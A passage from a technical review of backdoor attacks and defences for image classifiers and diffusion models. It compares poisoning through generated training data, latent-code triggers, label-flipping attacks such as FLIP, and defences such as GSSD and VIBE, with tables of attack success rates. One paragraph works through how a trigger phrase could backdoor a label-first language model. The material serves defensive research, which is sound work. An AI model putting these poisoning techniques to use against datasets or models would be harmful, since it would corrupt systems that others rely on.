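The classification test covers one dataset, one trigger and one target class. It also compares two networks, EDM and ResNet-18, that differ in architecture and training procedure as well as in what they learn to predict. Any of these differences could affect how quickly a network learns a rare patch. A better control would train the diffusion model's architecture to predict labels, much as Li and colleagues used one architecture for both kinds of text classifier.

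Diffusion classifiers are also so slow that they may suit a small number of important decisions, but not a stream of images.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or a larger version of the comparison. Later research on backdoors in diffusion models mostly studies what the models generate. For example, *BackdoorDM*, a 2025 benchmark, covers nine attacks on diffusion models and four defences, and evaluates them on generation.

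There also appears to be no published test of a backdoored label-first language model. Kasa and colleagues tested models on corrupted words, but those models had been trained on clean text. In theory, a backdoor should work if the trigger phrase is long enough. Suppose the phrase has five words, each with a loss (negative log-probability) of 5 nats under the true label, for a total of 25. If 8% of the texts with the target label start with this phrase, its first word has a loss of about 2.5 nats under that label, and the other four have almost none because the model predicts them with near certainty. The phrase then favours the target label by 22.5 nats, which could outweigh the rest of a short review. Discarding the words with the largest losses would be the natural counterpart of the image filter, and it would be easy to test.

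### Training ordinary classifiers on generated images

Pan and colleagues also tried to clean a dataset with a poisoned diffusion model. They trained a ResNet-50 on images the model generated instead of the poisoned originals. Besides the square trigger, they used a faint Hello Kitty overlay and a slight warping of the image. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Trigger and poisoning rate | ImageNette, original | ImageNette, generated | Caltech15, original | Caltech15, generated |
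|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 1% | 87.1% | 0.65% | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Square, 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Overlay, 1% | 64.6% | 1.4% | 83.0% | 47.7% |
| Overlay, 5% | 96.3% | 10.4% | 95.9% | 64.8% |
| Warping, 1% | 95.7% | 1.7% | 90.0% | 29.6% |
| Warping, 5% | 99.8% | 3.4% | 99.8% | 52.4% |

At 1% poisoning on ImageNette, the method removed all three backdoors almost completely. The phase transition may explain why. At this rate, most generated images with the trigger show the right content, so the classifier can learn the class without relying on the trigger. At 5%, many show the wrong content, so the generated set is backdoored too.

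The explanation does not fit every result. On Caltech15 at 5% poisoning, more than half of the images generated for the target label had a trigger and the wrong content, yet the square trigger's ASR was only 9.6%. The overlay and warping triggers kept much of their effect on the same dataset even at 1%, with only about 28 poisoned images. ASR also varied with the classifier's architecture. At 5% poisoning on ImageNette, the overlay's ASR after training on generated images was 10.4% for ResNet-50, 50.6% for VGG-16 and 68.0% for DenseNet-121.

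The method also lowers clean accuracy, by 2.5 to 7.6 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNette and by about 9 to 13 points on Caltech15. That loss may be acceptable for the small square trigger at a 1% poisoning rate. But an owner who doesn't know the trigger or the poisoning rate cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone.

In a clean-label test, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette images that had a trigger, correct labels and the small distortions that make clean-label attacks work on ordinary classifiers. The model again generated the trigger more often than it appeared in the training images, but this time it generated no images of the wrong class. Pan and colleagues suggest that the distortions have little effect on a diffusion model.

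Clean-label attacks could still work on a diffusion classifier, because the model still associates the trigger with the target label. An image of a truck with the trigger added would have a lower error around the trigger under that label than under "truck". Whether this outweighs the evidence from the truck itself depends on the model, and Pan and colleagues did not test it.

### Attacks through generated training data

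Many developers now add generated images to small training sets, which gives attackers a reason to design triggers that still appear in generated images. Lu and colleagues tested five clean-label triggers on CIFAR-10, adding each one to all or half of the target-class images before training a diffusion model. The table compares ordinary classifiers trained directly on poisoned images with classifiers trained on an equal mix of clean real images and generated ones. They matched the overall poisoning rates of the two groups at 5% and 2.5%.

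| Trigger | All poisoned: direct | All poisoned: through diffusion model | Half poisoned: direct | Half poisoned: through diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| Label-consistent | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Modified COMBAT | 97.7% | 79.8% | 93.3% | 65.2% |

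When every image in the target class was poisoned, simple trigger patterns survived best, while Narcissus and COMBAT, which rely on fine detail, lost much of their effect. Poisoning only half the target class weakened every attack because the model reproduced the trigger less consistently. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than without generated images, so a developer checking it would not have noticed the attack.

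These results limit what one can conclude from Pan and colleagues' 0.65%. In their experiment, generated images with a trigger and the right content did little harm, but the attacker had used a plain square as the trigger and poisoned few images. The same kind of generated image backdoored the classifier when the trigger was designed for correctly labelled images and the attacker poisoned a much larger share of the target class.

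Fine-tuning a large pretrained model can make the attack harder. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images with the COMBAT trigger, the classifier had an ASR of 2.5%. The attack failed mostly because the trigger leaked into images of other classes, where it no longer predicted the label. The ASR rose to 46.5% with a smoother trigger, training that kept the other classes clean, and a loss that separated clean from poisoned images.

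An attacker can also add the trigger while the images are being generated and leave the generator's training data alone. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, did this by altering the compressed code from which Stable Diffusion builds an image. Partway through generation, the attack changes the code z to

z′ = (1 + w)z + b

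where w and b are the same for every poisoned image. The attacker chooses them in advance so that a separate classifier assigns the altered images to the target class. The remaining steps of generation then blend the change into the picture. In a test with 20 people, participants did no better than chance at picking out the poisoned image from a group of five.

Xiang and colleagues tested six small datasets, with 20% of the target class poisoned. The new attack's ASR averaged 71.7% and ranged from 39.9% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98.3% on a subset of CIFAR-10. Older attacks that alter pixels mostly became weaker on generated images. COMBAT's average ASR, for example, fell from 22.7% on real images to 7.9%. A defence that uses a diffusion model to purify the training images reduced the new attack's ASR on the CIFAR-10 subset only to 78.3%.

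Attackers who train the diffusion model themselves have even more control. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) built models that occasionally add a coloured square to images of one chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the square appeared in 9% to 29% of that class's images under standard sampling and in no images of other classes. They report high attack success rates for classifiers trained on the images. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses Stable Diffusion to target classifiers trained on its images plus 8% of the real data.

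None of these attacks targets a diffusion classifier, and some go beyond poisoning a dataset because the attacker supplies the model or the generated images. They still matter to anyone building a diffusion classifier on a downloaded model, since the model's clean accuracy would not reveal a backdoor.

Trigger amplification can also help the defender. Pan and colleagues applied three existing backdoor detectors to training images and to images generated by the poisoned diffusion models. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Scores were higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.001. For the Hello Kitty overlay on CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, one detector's score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. Suspicious generated images can reveal that a dataset is poisoned and what the trigger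 looks like, but the dataset's owner still has to find the training images that contain it.

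## Using per-class density models to find poisoned examples

A density model that accurately fits a poisoned class is a poor classifier of triggered images, but it can help find poisoned training examples. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, fitted a density model to each labelled class and used these models to find and relabel suspicious images. They then trained an ordinary discriminative network on the cleaned data. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven attacks from about 92% to 0.48%. Most of the reduction seems to come from learning the features without labels, and a smaller part from the density models.

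### The defence step by step

The method, GSSD (generative self-supervised defence), works as follows:

1. Train a feature extractor on the poisoned images with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that ignores the labels.
2. For each label y, fit a density model p_y(z) to the features z of the images with that label.
3. Use the densities to decide which label, if any, is the attacker's target.
4. Score each image with the target label by comparing its density under that label with its highest density under any other label k: s(z) = p_y(z) / maxₖ p_k(z).
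5. Keep the least suspicious 30% of the target class, set aside the most suspicious 15% and discard the rest. Keep all images with other labels.
6. Train a ResNet-18 on the images kept.
7. Give each image set aside the label under which it has the highest density, leaving out the target, and fine-tune the network briefly on these images.

The Robust Generative classifier also fits a density to each labelled class, but on features that a network learned from the false labels.

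The density models are normalizing flows. A normalizing flow is an invertible function u = g(z), with learned parameters, that turns data with a complicated distribution into data with a simple one, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the original data is then

p(z) = p(u) · |det ∂u/∂z|

where the determinant measures how much g stretches the space around z. Suppose z is a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The flow u = 2z gives it a standard deviation of 1, and the density at z = 0 is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80. If g could only shift, rotate and stretch the data, each class would be a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix. GSSD's flows are more flexible, though still small. Each layer leaves some of the features unchanged and uses them to compute how to rescale and shift the others, so the inverse and the determinant remain easy to calculate. Training maximises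 the average of log p_y(z) over the images with label y.

Sabolić and colleagues model features rather than pixels because density models of raw images sometimes assign high density to images unlike any in their training data.

### How triggers affect label-free features

SimCLR trains a network to give similar features to randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of one image, and different features to different images. This training does not reward the network for linking a trigger to a label. Sabolić and colleagues found that adding a small square moved an image's features very little compared with the distance between different images. A dog image with the trigger therefore keeps features close to those of other dog images, even though it is labelled "airplane".

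If the trigger did not affect the features at all, the backdoor would become ordinary label noise. Suppose the attacker relabels 5,000 CIFAR-10 images as airplanes, spread evenly over the other nine classes. About one dog in nine is now labelled "airplane", and the features can't distinguish triggered dogs from clean ones, so an exact model still classifies triggered dogs as dogs. Half the images labelled "airplane" are poisoned, and a ninth of those are dogs, so a dog's density under "airplane" is 1/18 of its density under "dog", and a poisoned dog's score s is about 1/18. A real airplane has a much higher score, because its density under every other label is low.

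Other attacks push poisoned images away from every class. Clean-label attacks that distort their images heavily do this, and so did a large, strong trigger on photographs from 30 ImageNet classes. Sabolić and colleagues call such attacks disruptive. The distorted images have some density under their own label, since its model trained on them, and almost none under any other. Their scores are therefore even higher than those of clean images. (The paper's formula reverses the two directions, which contradicts its own explanation and is presumably a slip.)

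GSSD checks for both patterns to find the target class. It flags a label if that label's model gives unusually high average log-density to images with other labels, as the "airplane" model above would do for dogs, cats and trucks. It also flags a label if more than about 5% of its images form a separate group with very low density under all the other labels' models. In the second case, it keeps only 15% of the class and skips the relabelling, since the distorted images can't be reliably returned to their original classes.

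### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares GSSD with DBD and with using no defence. DBD is an earlier, discriminative counterpart to GSSD that also starts from self-supervised features. It trains a linear classifier on those features, keeps the labels of images with low loss and removes the other labels, then trains on both the labelled and unlabelled images.

| Attack | Share of training set poisoned | ASR, no defence | ASR, DBD | ASR, GSSD |
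|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 10% | 100% | 0.96% | 0.14% |
| Faint Hello Kitty overlay | 10% | 98.3% | 1.73% | 0.77% |
| Slight warping | 10% | 98.0% | 0.39% | 1.35% |
| Different faint pattern for each image | 10% | 100% | 0.53% | 0.62% |
| Clean-label | 2.5% | 99.3% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Adap-Patch | 1% | 80.9% | 1.77% | 0.23% |
| Adap-Blend | 1% | 64.9% | 99.97% | 0.22% |
| Average | | 91.6% | 15.05% | 0.48% |

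GSSD's clean accuracy averaged 92.6%, about two percentage points lower than the undefended networks'. Its attack success rate averaged 0.59% on the 30 ImageNet classes and 0.22% on a dataset of 30 people's faces.

Nearly all of GSSD's lead over DBD comes from Adap-Blend. On the other six attacks, the average ASR was 0.5% for GSSD and 0.9% for DBD. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are designed to defeat defences that separate poisoned from clean images in a network's features. In both, the attacker also includes triggered images with correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer marks an image as poisoned. This affects GSSD less because it tests whether an image's content contradicts its label.

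### Low poisoning rates and adaptive attacks

In tests with 1% to 20% of the training set poisoned, GSSD kept the ASR below 2%. When only 0.1% was poisoned, GSSD did not find the target class and so filtered nothing, and the small-square trigger had an ASR of 99.1%, the same as with no defence. DBD, which does not need to find the target class, reduced the ASR to 2.45%.

Fifty poisoned images make up 1% of the target class, with five or six from each of the other classes. A dog image's density under "airplane" is then only about 1/900 of its density under "dog". The method fails because a flow fitted to some 5,000 images can easily fail to capture so few examples.

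Sabolić and colleagues also tried one attack designed against GSSD. The attacker trains a separate self-supervised network and optimises a whole-image pattern to move the features of poisoned images towards the mean of the target class. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the ASR was 100% without a defence and 0.27% with GSSD. They suggest that the strong pattern also made the poisoned images resemble each other, so GSSD detected them as a group far from the other classes. But an attacker who knows about GSSD could much more simply poison 50 images with an ordinary square. GSSD also assumes a single target label, so attacks with several targets are outside its scope.

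### What each part contributes

Replacing the self-supervised features with features learned from the poisoned labels raised the ASR from 0.77% to 76.4% for the Hello Kitty overlay and from 0.14% to 6.0% for the square. Clean accuracy fell to between 75% and 77% for these two attacks. The warping attack still failed, with an ASR of 0.42%, so features learned from poisoned labels can sometimes be useful. Features from CLIP, which was trained on web images and captions without the poisoned labels, worked about as well as SimCLR's.

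Although GSSD is built around filtering, relabelling also matters more than one might expect. The table shows the ASR for four attacks with parts of GSSD removed.

| Training | Square | Overlay | Warping | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 100% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 81.0% |
| Poisoned data, then relabelled images | 1.5% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Filtered data | 95.9% | 51.0% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
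| Filtered data, then relabelled images | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Filtering alone barely weakened the backdoor triggered by the square, because a few missed poisoned images are enough to plant such a simple backdoor. Fine-tuning on the relabelled images removed most of the backdoor, even from a network trained on all the poisoned images, because the relabelled images show the trigger with labels other than the target.

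The new labels do not have to be correct for this to work, because even a wrong label weakens the link between trigger and target. For Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, GSSD's new labels matched the original classes only 42% and 37% of the time. Some of these errors are unavoidable. If 500 of the 5,500 images labelled "airplane" are poisoned, the 15% set aside is 825 images, so at least 325 real airplanes must receive a false label.

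To test the density models themselves, Sabolić and colleagues replaced them with a small discriminative network trained on the same features. It could not find the target class. When they told it the target, however, it filtered and relabelled about as well as the flows:

| Model used to filter and relabel | ASR, square | ASR, overlay | ASR, warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flows | 0.23% | 0.77% | 1.35% |
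| Discriminative network, told the target | 0.05% | 0.29% | 1.30% |

Clean accuracy was about a point lower with the discriminative network.

The discriminative classifier's failure to find the target class is partly a result of the test's design. GSSD's search relies on absolute densities, which a discriminative classifier doesn't provide, because its probabilities always sum to one, even for an image unlike every class. With 5,000 poisoned images, a classifier prevented from memorising the labels should disagree with thousands of "airplane" labels and far fewer of any other kind. Counting these disagreements would probably reveal the target, at least at high poisoning rates, but nobody appears to have run this control.

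### Logistic regression on label-free features

If features learned without labels don't capture the trigger, an ordinary classifier trained on them with the poisoned labels should already resist a backdoor. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025) tested this in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, using fixed features from the public network DINOv2. They fitted a logistic regression without any filtering and compared it with their method, VIBE, on the same features.

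| Dataset | ASR, logistic regression | ASR, VIBE | Clean accuracy, logistic regression | Clean accuracy, VIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 3.7% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 83.0% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, logistic regression was almost safe from the attacks even though it doesn't model the inputs. But the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 reached 17.8% with the Hello Kitty overlay, so DINOv2's features capture some triggers.

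CIFAR-100 is the exception because it has only 500 images per class. Poisoning 10% of the dataset therefore adds about 5,000 false examples to the target class, making it about 12 times as large as any other. Logistic regression also lost much of its clean accuracy, which suggests it may simply have predicted the target label too often. The share of untriggered images it assigned to the target would show how much of the 57.7% comes from a true backdoor.

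VIBE treats the correct label as hidden, much as CausalNL and DELTA do. It scales each feature vector v to length one and describes each class l as a round cloud on the resulting sphere, centred on μ_l. With class frequencies π_l, Bayes' rule gives

p(l | x) = exp(κ vᵀμ_l + log π_l) / Σₖ exp(κ vᵀμₖ + log πₖ)

where κ sets how tight the clouds are. Training alternates between two steps. One estimates the correct label of every image from the current model and the label it came with, while holding the total for each class to the frequencies π. The other updates the model to fit these estimates and to predict the given labels from them.

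The formula comes from a generative model, but it is also the softmax layer of an ordinary network with scaled features. VIBE fits labels given images and never maximises the likelihood of the images, so it is discriminative in the sense used here. Its protection comes from features learned without labels and an explicit model of false labels. With features learned from the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, VIBE had an average ASR of 3.2% over eight attacks, including one with ten target classes. Unlike GSSD, it stayed robust with 0.1% of the data poisoned. It did worse than GSSD's reported results on Adap-Patch (8.6%) and Adap-Blend (9.0%), though the two papers did not compare the methods directly.

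Clean-label attacks show more need for something like a density model. VIBE corrects false labels, and these attacks have none. Its authors therefore added a step that groups images by their nearest neighbours in feature space and deletes the most distant group if it lies far enough from the rest. Further tests in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* give the ASR with and without this step:

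| Clean-label attack | Without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent, as in the GSSD tests | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| SIG | 45.0% | 14.7% |
| CLBA | 89.3% | 14.1% |

A density model can detect a group of images far from every class, which a classifier's probabilities cannot reveal. The remaining 14% is also a reason for caution about GSSD, because the GSSD paper tests only the label-consistent attack, the easiest of the three for VIBE.

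Outlier detection also depends on the number of poisoned images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) looks for them in CLIP's training data by measuring how isolated each image is from its nearest neighbours. Images with the same trigger cluster together, so a poisoned image looks isolated only while its cluster has fewer members than the number of neighbours examined. This kind of test therefore works best at low poisoning rates, whereas GSSD's search for the target class fails when the rate is very low.

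### Checking labels when the images are untouched

An attacker can plant a backdoor without putting a trigger in any training image. The FLIP attack trains networks on an ordinary backdoored dataset, then searches for false labels on clean images that make a new network follow the same course of training. Changing 3% of CIFAR-10's labels this way made a network classify 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) uses FLIP to compare the features a defence uses with the score it computes from them.

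One of their scores is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. They measured its quality by AUROC, the probability that a random mislabelled image looks more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. When the attack targeted dogs and cats, the results were:

- 0.546, close to chance, on features from a network trained on the poisoned labels;
- 0.967 on DINOv2 features;
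- 0.995 on features from the same kind of network as the first, trained on correct labels.

The last figure is a control, since a defender with correct labels would not need to check them. It shows that features learned from labels can still be suitable for finding poisoned examples. Fitting the false labels makes the features less suitable, because it moves mislabelled dogs towards the cats in feature space.

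The choice of score still matters once the features are good. Another of their scores compares an image with the mean of each class:

maxₖ fᵀμₖ − fᵀμ_y

where f is the image's feature vector and μ_y the mean for its label. If every class is a round cloud of the same size on the sphere, this is proportional to the log of the highest density under any label divided by the density under the image's own. It is thus a simple version of GSSD's score. Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images by each score, about 5% to 6% of the training set, and retrained the network. The ASR below counts only triggered images from the source class.

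| Score on DINOv2 features | AUROC, dog to cat | ASR, dog to cat | ASR, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| Neighbours' labels | 0.967 | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| Class means | 0.951 | 23.0% | 0.4% |
| Class means without outliers | 0.951 | 25.7% | 0.2% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% | 51.3% |

Confident Learning is a standard method for finding label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities. It had a higher AUROC than the class means for dogs and cats, but the retrained network's ASR was more than twice as high. AUROC measures the whole ranking, including the majority of images that no defender would delete, whereas the retrained network depends on which few thousand images rank highest and are deleted. Dey and Islam conclude that defences should be judged by the retrained network.

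They also compared the class means with SPECTRE, a defence that FLIP's creators recommend. SPECTRE searches the poisoned network's own features for unusual variation within each class. It cut the ASR for trucks to 1.0%, but only by deleting 20% of every class, or 10,000 images in total. For dogs, the ASR was still 51.3%.

Label-free features do not help every method. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups without comparing images with other classes. In detecting dogs mislabelled as cats, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. A network that has learned the backdoor separates the poisoned images from the rest of the class, but DINOv2 has not learned it, so its features need not separate them.

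The class means failed against an attacker who knew the score and chose only flips that looked unsuspicious. On dogs, they detected 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour score detected 58.5% of the same flips. Restricting the choice of flips also weakened the attack. Its ASR after deletion was about 24%, only 4 to 5 points lower than without any defence. Dey and Islam did not test an attacker who redesigned the flips from scratch, so a stronger attack is possible.

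These experiments cover one dataset, one network design and one effective trigger. Together with the GSSD ablations and the logistic regression results, they roughly indicate where the protection comes from. On CIFAR-10, features learned without labels reduce the ASR from around 90% to below 10% for most attacks, even with plain logistic regression. Density models help with much of what remains by ranking doubtful labels and detecting images that resemble no class, but a discriminative classifier can do some of this too. Neither GSSD nor these label checks uses a generative model as the final classifier.

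### Poisoning the features

Features learned without labels protect against false labels, but an attacker can also poison the images a network learns them from. *DEFUSE* (2026), a defence for self-supervised networks, treats poisoned images in the unlabelled training data as one of two common threats.

*Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* tests CTRL, an attack designed to make a self-supervised network give triggered images features like those of the target class. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR features, the ASR was 64.3% for logistic regression, 30.6% for DBD and 26.8% for VIBE. Cleaning the feature extractor with MIMIC reduced the ASR to 7.7%, 0.0% and 4.2% respectively, but lowered clean accuracy, for example from 84.5% to 71.6% for VIBE. Saving the poisoned images in the usual format, with whole-number colour values, removed the attack's effect.

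A downloaded network such as DINOv2 avoids this threat if its provider is trustworthy, but its features have to suit the data. DINOv2 suits CIFAR-10 well. Without any training on that dataset, it produces features that let a nearest-neighbour classifier label 96.3% of the images correctly. Dey and Islam warn that the features of medical scans or satellite images may not form such clear groups, but they did not test any.
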